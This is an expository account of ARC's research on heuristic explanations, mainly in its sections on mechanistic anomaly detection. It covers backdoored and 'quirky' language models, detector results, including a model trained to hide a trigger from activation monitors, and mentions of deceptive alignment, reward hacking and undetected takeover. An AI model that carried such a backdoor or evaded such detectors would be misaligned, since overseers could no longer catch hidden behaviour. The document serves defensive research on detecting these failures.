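ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions. In both, the running time should grow roughly as n × m, where n is the width of the matrix and m the number of known entries.

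1. Given m entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, does any positive semidefinite completion exist?
2. Given a matrix A and a list of m entries of AAᵀ, can one find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with AAᵀ on those entries?

The full matrix AAᵀ is always a correct answer to the second question, but calculating it would take too long. ARC would also pay for a proof that a fast algorithm was unlikely to exist. It allowed small errors of size ε and wanted the running time to depend on ε only through the logarithm of 1/ε, so that each extra decimal place of precision would add little time.

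Nobody solved either problem within the three months. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* reported that ARC paid $500 each for three partial contributions, from Elad Hazan, from Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos, and from Shalev Ben-David. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it had probably not overlooked a simple answer. It guessed that a running time polynomial in 1/ε was possible but the logarithmic one was not. Angell (2024) soon gave solutions with polynomial dependence on 1/ε by turning the questions into a standard type of optimisation problem.

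The contest led ARC to weaken what it required of an estimator. It had hoped for one that would never give a negative estimate of vᵀAAᵀv for any vector v. It now required a nonnegative estimate only for a particular v, once the estimator had received a proof for that v. A theorem by Eric Neyman of ARC also supported the weaker requirement. He showed that no fast estimator can meet ARC's other requirements and also respect a proof covering all cases at once, unless P = PP, which would imply P = NP. ARC stated explicitly which property it was giving up and why, but warned that few outsiders would be able to follow the explanation.

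### Tests on real networks

Christiano had encouraged other researchers to test MAD on backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, so the experimenter knows which mechanism produced each output. He also suggested more natural cases, such as a story in which a character answers a question wrongly, either because the model can't answer it or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know the answer.

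The "quirky" models of Alex Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob, provided an early test. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they fitted a bell curve in many dimensions to internal measurements from Alice's easy questions. A hard question then got a high anomaly score if its measurements x lay far from the average μ, allowing for their usual spread Σ:

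score = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The detector had no examples of Bob's behaviour to work from. It had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's, although both were unlike the easy questions it started with.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, then tried detectors that estimate how much each part of a network contributes to its answer. This is closer to asking why the model gave the answer. But the group's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that none of these methods consistently did better than simpler ones that use only internal activations.

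Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder. They suspected that earlier detectors had partly been recognising the names Alice and Bob, so they used 16 names for each type of character and kept the names in the trusted examples separate from those in the test. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test examples from the hardest. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection 1. These are the averages across their detectors for four of the tasks:

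| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection was good on arithmetic and often no better than guessing elsewhere. Some of the failures have explanations other than weak detectors. On a few tasks Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob, and on the population task the correct answers changed from all "true" in the trusted examples to all "false" in Alice's test examples. But Llama had learned the quirky behaviour for both populations and sentiment, and the detectors still mostly missed it. Encouragingly, the detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree, so they were not just detecting wrong answers. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all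 models and tasks, and that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better tests.

Newer work has done much better on backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its loss changes on each input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, so an input whose loss does not move with that of any trusted example is suspicious. On a standard collection of backdoored image models, their method scored 0.93 on a scale that combines blocked attacks with preserved accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. They picked the alarm threshold that gave the highest score, which a user facing an unknown attack could not do.

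In one of their language models, the trigger was a user biography that implied the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on the measure Johnston and colleagues used, and the best older method scored 0.76. On a model trained to make its internal activations look normal when the trigger was present, the new method scored 1.00 and the best older method scored 0.91. The new method takes more computation than the older methods and needs examples for which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers.

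It is less clear that this would work on a deceptively aligned model. The theory behind the method assumes that a hidden mechanism mostly depends on changes to the weights that do not affect normal behaviour. This assumption fits a backdoor, which someone adds to a working model. In Christiano's paperclip example, the honest and the dishonest predictions use the same parts of the model, so their losses might well move together. Neither Keenan and colleagues nor the EleutherAI researchers used heuristic explanations, so their results are only weak evidence on whether ARC's version of MAD is possible.

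### MAD in 2026

In its 2024 overview, the Alignment Research Center still called MAD the most promising approach it knew for telling mechanisms apart. In 2026, Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that ARC had not recently spent much time on how to use the causes of a model's regularities, because he expected finding explanations at all to be the bottleneck. He added in the comments that ARC would still have to deal with those causes at some point, because otherwise its estimates could miss a takeover that people would fail to notice even if they investigated.

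In *A Mike's-Eye View*, which the Alignment Research Center published the same year, the researcher Mike Winer listed five ingredients of ARC's plan and marked only MAD as optional. He thought a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic about MAD, but he could not begin to explain how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. ARC had expected significant progress within six months. More than three years later, Winer wrote that MAD was "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody had turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

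## Scoring an explanation by surprise accounting, 2024

MAD depends on finding an explanation of a model's normal behaviour, and ARC hoped to find one by gradient descent. This requires a numerical score for explanations, and it was not obvious what the score should be. Checking validity, as one would for a proof, is not enough, because a heuristic explanation can be poor without being invalid. If a model chooses between ten answers, "it has ten options, so it is right 10 per cent of the time" is a heuristic explanation of its accuracy, though a very crude one. Ranking explanations by how close their estimates are to the true value doesn't work either, because a list of the model's outputs on every input gives exactly the right accuracy and explains nothing.

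Christiano and colleagues had run into this problem in 2022. They claimed only that a proof resembles an explanation more than an estimate from random samples does. In an appendix to their paper, they considered adding up the surprise that remains after an explanation, but had doubts about counting every step. In June 2024, Jacob Hilton turned the idea into a score called surprise accounting in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

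### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

The post started from a study of ordinary proofs that ARC had funded. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to output the largest of K whole numbers, a task called max-of-K. In the main experiments K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. The 151 networks they trained averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

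Each network was a one-layer transformer, a much simpler relative of today's language models. Its one attention head set how much attention each number in the input received. From the network's weights, Gross and colleagues worked out that the head gave larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copied whatever it attended to into the output.

They used this knowledge to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof has two parts: a program that calculates a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for any network with the same architecture, this number is never higher than that network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program. These are some of their results, with the trivial proof added for comparison.

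| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking triples, and assume the worst about what this leaves out | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding uneven quantities | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| State that accuracy is at least zero | None | 0% |

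The proof in the second row depends on how attention mixes its inputs. For any input, the proof considers simpler ones made from only its largest number, its last number and at most one other. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. Checking only the simpler inputs cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee by less than five percentage points. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points, because the shorter proofs lump together all the numbers well below the largest and assume they do the most damage possible.

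A bound quickly becomes loose when it assumes the worst about several errors at once. One simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, accounts for almost all of the table of attention scores, and replacing the whole table with that pattern causes only a small error. But the table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy they could prove was trivial.

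ARC expected the same thing to happen in large networks, to a greater degree. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no structure is also hard. For example, nobody had proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there was no reason to expect anything else. In an image network, one neuron may detect curves by reading another neuron that detects them earlier. A proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, whereas interpretability researchers assume no such neuron exists until someone finds it.

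This is a good argument, but the experiment gives it limited support. The networks had one layer and did a toy task, and a single trick doubled the accuracy that the shortest proofs could establish, so some of the looseness may be due to nobody having found better tricks yet. Gross and colleagues still shared the worry. They speculated that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up from layer to layer, and suggested heuristic guarantees as a possible solution.

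### Two kinds of surprise

In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. Hilton's score for an explanation π is

total surprise = surprise of π + surprise of the behaviour given π

The surprise of an explanation π counts how often π "just worked out" for no apparent reason, or how many free parameters it has. The surprise of the behaviour given π measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be for someone who accepted π. These two terms play the same roles as the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but they can be added because both are in bits. A vague explanation has little surprise of its own but leaves much of the behaviour surprising. A list of every output leaves no surprise in the behaviour, but the list itself has as much surprise as it removes.

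The score therefore provides a standard for what counts as an explanation. If a network has memorised a set of unrelated facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation. If the network has learned a rule that generates the facts, an explanation that uses the rule should have a lower total than the lookup table, which is then no longer good enough.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates arranged like a knockout tournament, and a final gate combines the two results. NOT gates sit on some of the wires, apparently at random. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs, and the task is to explain why.

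| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output could equally be TRUE or FALSE, so each of the 256 TRUEs carries 1 bit of surprise. The largest single saving comes from looking at the last gate. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE then carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. Noticing that the gate is an OR adds 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. This explanation is not a proof, because an OR gate can output FALSE.

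Next, compare each wire in the top half with the matching wire in the bottom half. Among the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate. In the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. These 15 coincidences add 15 bits. They also mean that the halves tend to disagree. At the start, matching wires always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If nothing is known about the AND and OR gates, each layer halves the correlation on average, so at the final gate it is −1/8. Two wires that tend to disagree are less likely to be FALSE together, which raises the probability of TRUE:

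0.75 + 0.25 × 1/8 = 0.78125

The remaining surprise falls by about 15.08 bits, so the pattern is barely worth its 15.

Its value becomes clear with the last observation, that every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair. By De Morgan's laws (for instance, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)"), the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

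A better explanation probably doesn't exist, because Hilton built the circuit this way. He picked the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the halves with an OR. This fixed seven gates and 14 possible NOTs in the bottom half, the final gate, and the match between the two wires leading into it. That makes 23 binary choices, which equals the surprise in the explanation. ARC proposes this comparison as a general test. If the total surprise equals the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

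The best explanation here is a proof, but for other circuits it might not be. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the outputs as random.

### An estimate for a max-of-K network

With the post, ARC released a heuristic explanation of a trained network. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) estimated the soft accuracy of a max-of-K transformer without running it on any inputs. Soft accuracy is the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. The network took a sequence of ten different numbers from 1 to 64, so it had about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs.

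The estimator deals separately with each possible largest number v. It predicts the probability Aᵥ that the network will give to v when v is correct, and then takes the average:

estimate = Σᵥ Aᵥ × P(the largest number is v)

To find Aᵥ, it tracks whole distributions through the network instead of only their means. It stores each distribution as ten numbers: the mean of the lowest tenth of the values, the mean of the next tenth, and so on. To combine two quantities, it treats them as independent, computes all 100 combinations, sorts them, and averages them in groups of ten. With one group instead of ten, this would be the simplest method from the 2022 paper, which tracks only means.

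The estimator can calculate the distributions of the attention scores almost exactly. It needs the presumption of independence to turn scores into shares of attention. If X is the exponential of the score for the largest number, and Y₁ to Y₉ are the same for the other nine, the largest number's share is

X / (X + Y₁ + … + Y₉)

The estimator treats all ten as independent, which isn't quite true. For example, no number can appear twice. The estimator assumes independence again when it adds up the contributions to each possible answer.

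On the fully trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true soft accuracy was 0.99990. Because a network this accurate is a weak test of the method, Wu also added random noise to all the weights, which reduced its accuracy by varying amounts. Over 100 noisy versions, the estimate was on average 2.5 percentage points too high. Wu was "somewhat satisfied" and didn't think he had cherry-picked the method, because it had few settings to adjust and he had not used its performance to decide how to change it. However, using more groups consistently lowered the estimate.

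As ARC wrote, these estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but the comparison is loose. Wu's network took ten numbers as input, while the main networks in the proof study took four. He also measured soft accuracy, and the proofs gave lower bounds, which can't exceed the true accuracy. An estimate can, as Wu's usually did, so it is not a guarantee.

More importantly, nobody had scored the explanation. Wu wrote that he had not done the careful accounting and strongly suspected that the total would be over budget. The budget is the amount of optimisation that could have gone into the network, which he took to be roughly its number of parameters, or 8,512 by the dimensions he gives. His estimator reads three tables of 64 × 64 entries, or 12,288 numbers, any of which might work out by chance. He thought that, if the total could be reduced at all, one might do it by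 starting from a naive guess about each distribution and counting only the bits needed to correct it. He also had no way to apply the estimator to a single input, which MAD would require.

### Explaining a circuit or replacing it

A reader of ARC's post remarked that surprise accounting sounded a lot like the minimum description length principle, a standard way to choose between statistical models. That principle prefers the model M that gives the shortest total description of some data D:

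L(M) + L(D | M)

where L is a length in bits. A complicated model costs more to describe but leaves less of the data unexplained. ARC's post itself compares the score to the Bayesian information criterion, which makes a similar trade-off between a model's fit and its number of parameters.

Hilton agreed that the basic idea was the same, but said that it applied to a different problem. Minimum description length selects a model for a dataset. In the Boolean example, the dataset would presumably be the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, and the shortest description would be a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. If it had to use the permitted gates, "x₁ or not x₁" would do. Such a circuit has the right outputs but does not help explain the one ARC was given. Surprise accounting keeps the given circuit fixed and scores explanations of why it behaves as it does.

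This difference matters for safety because two models may behave identically in every test for different reasons, which is the problem mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is meant to address. A method that replaced the model with the simplest one that fits its behaviour would discard the evidence of those reasons.

Surprise accounting is still closely connected to compression if one treats the circuit itself as the data. Writing the circuit down gate by gate takes 45 binary choices, one for each of the 15 AND or OR gates and one for each of the 30 wires that might have a NOT. Someone who already knows the 23-bit pattern needs only 22 more choices, so the surprise of the explanation is also the amount by which it shortens the description of the circuit. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, which the Alignment Research Center published in 2026, Mike Winer's best guess was that certain kinds of compression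 are the right way to communicate a model's structure. He drew on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, and on sophistication, which tries to count only the structured part of that program and not the random part.

### What counts as a bit

The OR gate counts for only 1 bit because ARC assumed that each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. A reader questioned this, and added that the explanation must also specify which gate it is about. Picking out one of the 15 gates would add another 3.9 bits. Hilton replied that the choice was "somewhat arbitrary". The calculation relies on what he called a reference class, in this case circuits with random gates and random NOTs. He described its arbitrariness as an obstacle to formalising the whole method, and said that a forthcoming ARC paper would discuss the issue but not resolve it.

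If all 16 possible gates with two inputs were equally likely, the final gate would add 4 bits of surprise and the seven matching pairs 28, so the full explanation would have 47 bits instead of 23. It would still easily beat having no explanation. But the two middle explanations in ARC's table differ by less than a tenth of a bit, and a small change in the rules could reverse their order. Neural networks have no obvious reference class. Hilton wanted to allow explanations that use several reference classes at once, or even subjective ones that do not correspond to any precise set of probabilities.

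It is also unclear where the explanation ends and the estimator begins. In the circuit example, the explanation comes to 23 bits whether one counts the bits needed to store it or the improbability that a random circuit would fit it. But a programmer could build the whole pattern into the estimator, along with a switch that turns it on. The explanation would then be a single bit, "on", and the score would look much better although nobody had understood anything more. To prevent this, one would have to count the estimator's contents, or perhaps its computation, in the score. Wu found separating the estimator from the explanation so confusing in his own work that he treated them as one object.

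A reader thought the phrase "just worked out" might refer to the number of inputs on which the explanation held, and suggested counting how many facts about the circuit have to be true. Hilton agreed that this was clearer for the example. He had wanted to allow for redundancy, so that checking what part of a circuit does on one input would not be counted again if someone had already explained that part.

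### Adding up surprise over too many inputs

ARC could add up the surprise for all 256 inputs to its circuit. Wu's network has far too many inputs for that, and a network that takes real numbers has infinitely many. Another reader pointed out that the example starts from a fact ARC had already checked, that the output is always TRUE. In practice, people want to know whether a model will ever do something terrible, and they don't know the answer in advance.

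Hilton suggested sampling random inputs, observing that a model misbehaves on fewer than one in a million of them, finding the explanation of this observation with the lowest total surprise, and then seeing what it implies about all the other inputs. He thought the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one for the weaker claim that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99 per cent of the time, and anyone who found it would learn that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

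The number of samples then affects which explanation scores better. After m random inputs that all give TRUE, the explanation "the final gate is an OR" has a total of about 1 + 0.415m bits, while the full explanation still has 23. The OR explanation therefore scores better with up to 53 samples, and the full explanation scores better with 54 or more. This is reasonable for a statistical method, because a short run of TRUEs might be luck, but it means that an explanation's score depends on how much evidence one decides to count as well as on the network. If a catastrophe is too rare to appear in any sample, two explanations that disagree only about the catastrophe may fit the samples equally well.

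Hilton also suggested starting with the best explanation of a model's overall loss, which should capture much about how the model works, and then adjusting it to focus on the rare cases. He added that ARC had been considering objectives other than surprise accounting for this purpose.

### From a training objective to a definition

ARC had planned to set up a general form of explanation with free parameters, and to train these by gradient descent to lower the total surprise. This would have to happen while the model was training, so that the explanation could account for how training had shaped the model, including any backdoor. ARC would then use the trained explanation for MAD, for ELK, or to check directly that the model had some desired property.

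The post left out many of the details, and the example gives little idea of how the search would go. Dmitry Vaintrob made this criticism in a comment on the 2024 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He thought the post on surprise accounting was excellent, but he said it showed how to measure the quality of an explanation for someone who already had an interpretation of the system and good assumptions about independence, and did not show that heuristic arguments would lead anyone to understand a system better. The circuit example supports his point, since the circuit's designer knew the answer in advance. Hilton called the comment probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began, and said his reply did not fully rebut it. He wrote that ARC's research had been moving towards less specific ideas of what an explanation must be.

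In 2025 ARC adopted a different standard, which compares an estimate's accuracy with that of random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the earlier work had "no particular benchmark" for deciding when its methods were good enough. Surprise accounting did have a target, the amount of optimisation behind the behaviour. But a benchmark also has to produce a number that people can agree on, and ARC had not produced one for any trained network when it introduced the score.

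It did so later for a network with ten parameters, in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models. The total was about 40 bits, which plausibly matched the amount of optimisation that produced the network. ARC still uses the score to define full understanding of a model, but writes that this is harder to achieve than matching random sampling and that "we are less focused on this".

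## Conditions for a heuristic estimator and the no-coincidence conjecture, 2024 to 2025

Surprise accounting compares explanations of the same behaviour, but it does not settle how an estimator should turn an explanation into a number, or whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation. ARC published work on the first question in October 2024 and on the second in February 2025. In both cases, it built on research from 2023 and tried to replace an intuition with an exact statement.

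### Errors an estimator should not foresee

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Andrea Lincoln, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu returned to the estimator G from 2022. The requirements listed in 2022 were not enough to define it. An estimator can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs, which Neyman studied further in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), and still behave unreasonably. The researchers therefore looked for another condition, starting from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

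The running example is the sum, Y, of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Someone who has not worked out any of the roots has no reason to favour one digit over another, so the best guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9. Let π₁₀₁ be a proof of the digit for √101, π₁₀₂ a proof of the digit for √102, and so on. For instance, one can prove that the digit for √101 is 5 by checking that 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049876².

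| Arguments given to G | Calculation | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| π₁₀₁ | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| π₁₀₁ and π₁₀₂ | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| All twenty | Sum of the actual digits | 78 |

The second argument moves the estimate from 90.5 down to 90. But an estimator that has only the first argument has no grounds for expecting a fall, since the next digit could as easily have been a 9. If someone asks it to estimate what its own estimate will be after the second argument, it should return 90.5. This is iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ contained in it,

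G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The condition is modeled on a law of probability theory, under which a rational person's current best guess is also their best prediction of their future best guess. If they expected to raise it later, they would already have raised it.

The second condition, error orthogonality, covers errors that some other estimate might reveal. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

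G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is the error that remains in the estimate of Y after G has used all the arguments in Π. The second is an estimate of something else, using only arguments from Π. The condition requires G to treat the two as uncorrelated. If they were correlated, adding some multiple of the second factor to the estimate of Y would improve it, and G should have done that already.

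For example, let X be the digit for √101. Once G has taken π₁₀₁ into account, any error left in its estimate of Y comes from the other nineteen digits, so X doesn't help predict it. Before G is given π₁₀₁, a high X means that its estimate of 90 is probably too low, and the covariance between X and the error is 8.25, the variance of a random digit. The condition allows this because it only rules out errors that G could have predicted from arguments it already had.

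Both conditions concern consistency, and a consistent estimator can still be systematically wrong. For example, an estimator that initially estimated 9 for every digit could satisfy iterated estimation, because it would also predict that π₁₀₁ would show a 9.

The researchers also worried that an estimator might satisfy the conditions "by fiat", by checking whether a quantity was one of its own estimates and, if so, returning the answer needed to satisfy the condition. They wanted the property to follow from how G handles quantities in general, and did not know whether linearity and respect for proofs would rule out this shortcut. Their other worry was that the conditions are awkward to use in a search for G, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains G's own code, which nobody has written yet.

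### An average in place of the outer estimate

To avoid both problems, the researchers replaced the outer G with an ordinary average over many quantities of the same kind. An estimator f is "X-accurate" over a distribution D of quantities Y if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0, averaging over D

Here X is some easily computed predictor of Y. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the estimator is f = 3c₂. Its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with f. But they are correlated with c₁, so f is not c₁-accurate, and adding 2c₁ to f would make it perfect. The estimator that always guesses 9 fails this kind of test because its average error over many digits isn't zero.

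A good heuristic estimator G would have to be accurate for many predictors at once, so it would have to merge the arguments behind them. The researchers tried this on two problems.

The first was to estimate the average product of n normal variables with mean zero and known covariances. The exact answer is a sum over every way of pairing the variables. Four variables have three pairings, and twenty have 654,729,075. Some very large parts of the sum are easy to compute, so a natural approach is to use them as predictors in a linear regression. The researchers proved that finding the right regression weights is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. They conjectured that no other exactly accurate method would be fast either. Approximate accuracy is achievable under some assumptions, but they left the general case open.

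The second problem was the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) it is ad + bc. Three rough estimates come from the row sums, the column sums and the total of all the entries. Regression can combine them here, but the result may be absurd. For 2 × 2 matrices with standard normal entries, the regression estimate works out as

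0.8 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.4 × (total estimate)

For the matrix with rows (100, 1) and (1, 1), this gives about −369. The permanent is actually 101, and a matrix of positive numbers can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the total estimate never gives a negative answer for such a matrix. This method has a reasonable heuristic argument behind it but fails the accuracy test.

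The researchers concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right formalization. One version of their principle was hard to use, they had rejected another, and they had found no estimator that satisfied the whole list. This is a modest result after two years, although they reported it plainly, and because of their hardness proof others won't need to try the same approach. By then, ARC had mostly turned to representing explanations as models of how a network's internal activations are distributed instead.

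### From Gowers's principle to a statement about circuits

Even a perfectly behaved estimator needs good arguments to make good estimates, and sometimes there might be none. In 2023 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a "no-coincidence principle", that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 3 made up 11 per cent of the decimal digits of π instead of 10 per cent, mathematicians would expect to find a reason.

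The reason does not have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a convincing heuristic explanation for this bias, but when Neyman wrote about it in 2025, they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Neyman's post, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit takes a string of bits and passes it through gates that never lose information, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, a program whose running time is at most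 polynomial in the size of the circuit, with two features:

1. If C has the property P, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts the pair (C, π).
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V rejects every possible advice string.

P plays the part of the outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C scrambled its inputs like a random permutation, each would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends the same way. The chance that none does is then

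(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 20, a typical circuit should have about a million such inputs, and the chance of having none is about one in 10^455,000. Neyman suggested drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 of these circuits, so we should not expect any of them to have P by chance.

A circuit that flips every bit has P, because it turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. This structure is obvious, and a short advice string could point it out. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some structure that an advice string can reveal.

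V does not have to be certain that P holds before accepting a circuit. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the remaining 2n with no visible pattern. A counterexample to P is an input that ends in n zeros and whose output does too, which here depends only on the last 2n bits. Those bits have 2ⁿ settings that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving a counterexample. On average about one setting does, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Nothing distinguishes the circuits of this type that satisfy P from those that don't, so V will presumably have to accept all of them when the advice states that the first n bits never change. A proof checker could not accept circuits for which P is false, but V can accept these because they are a tiny fraction of random circuits.

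The calculation treats a random circuit as a random permutation. Gowers also conjectured that no efficient observer could tell the two apart if the circuit is deep enough. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes his conjecture as still wide open, since a proof would imply that P ≠ NP. ARC needs only the much weaker result that the property is rare, and Hilton thought ARC would have to abandon the no-coincidence conjecture if the property turned out to be common. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, point to a 2025 theorem by Gay and colleagues, which establishes that the outputs of a random reversible circuit are nearly independent and therefore that the property is rare.

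### Versions that ARC discarded

ARC turned to reversible circuits after several easier settings had failed. In one of these, random networks of points and lines, an extreme surplus of triangles turned out always to have a short, quickly checkable explanation, but for reasons ARC found uninteresting. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents, and ARC decided that none of these settings was rich enough.

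ARC then tried ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and defined the coincidence as an output of 1 for every input. Many natural kinds of deep random circuit output the same bit for every input, so this is no coincidence. A verifier could also ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. The coincidence could instead be that a circuit with 2n inputs and n outputs never outputs all zeros. Sampling is useless for checking this, because a circuit might output all zeros too rarely for anyone to see it. But ordinary random circuits still don't behave like random functions, and random reversible circuits come much closer.

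The choice of gates matters even then. One reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, a standard reversible gate, always sends all zeros to all zeros. No such circuit could have P, so the conjecture would be vacuously true. Neyman's distribution avoids this because it draws from all 40,320 reversible gates on three bits.

### A claim that could be false

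Some researchers ARC spoke to shared its intuition that surprising structure always has an explanation, and others did not, but they had little to argue about because the principle was informal. Neyman wanted to state ARC's belief more concretely, partly so that someone could show it to be wrong. ARC described its belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for its whole agenda. It wrote that if the conjecture were false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

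This left ARC more open to being proved wrong than it had been in 2021, when it judged for itself whether a failure story was plausible. Disproving the conjecture would not necessarily refute ARC's view of explanations, since the conjecture might be false only because of a flaw in its wording. But ARC thought the conjecture was more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one.

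A refutation would be extremely hard to find. A single offending input shows that a circuit lacks property P, but showing that a circuit has it seems much harder. A verifier that could do so for every circuit, with no false acceptances, would exist only if NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think that NP ≠ coNP, but nobody has proved it. If NP did equal coNP, the conjecture would be true, because a perfect verifier also meets the 99 per cent requirement. So any refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, as the computer scientist Glauber De Bona noted in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

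The conjecture may also be hard to prove. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some enormous circuit has P by chance. ARC does consider it realistic to find a particular verifier that very likely works. Someone might also show that the conjecture is false if a common cryptographic assumption holds, which would be damaging enough even without an unconditional disproof. Although the conjecture is exact, the evidence that would change ARC's mind about it would probably fall short of proof.

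### Doubts and partial results

Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to ARC's replies to readers. Aaronson, one of the sceptics, suggests in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025) that when a network or circuit has such an unlikely property, the default might be that it does so "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". The counting argument does not rule this out. It suggests that a circuit with P has some structure, because it is hard to believe that the circuit has P by luck, but it does not guarantee that a short string can convey that structure to a fast verifier.

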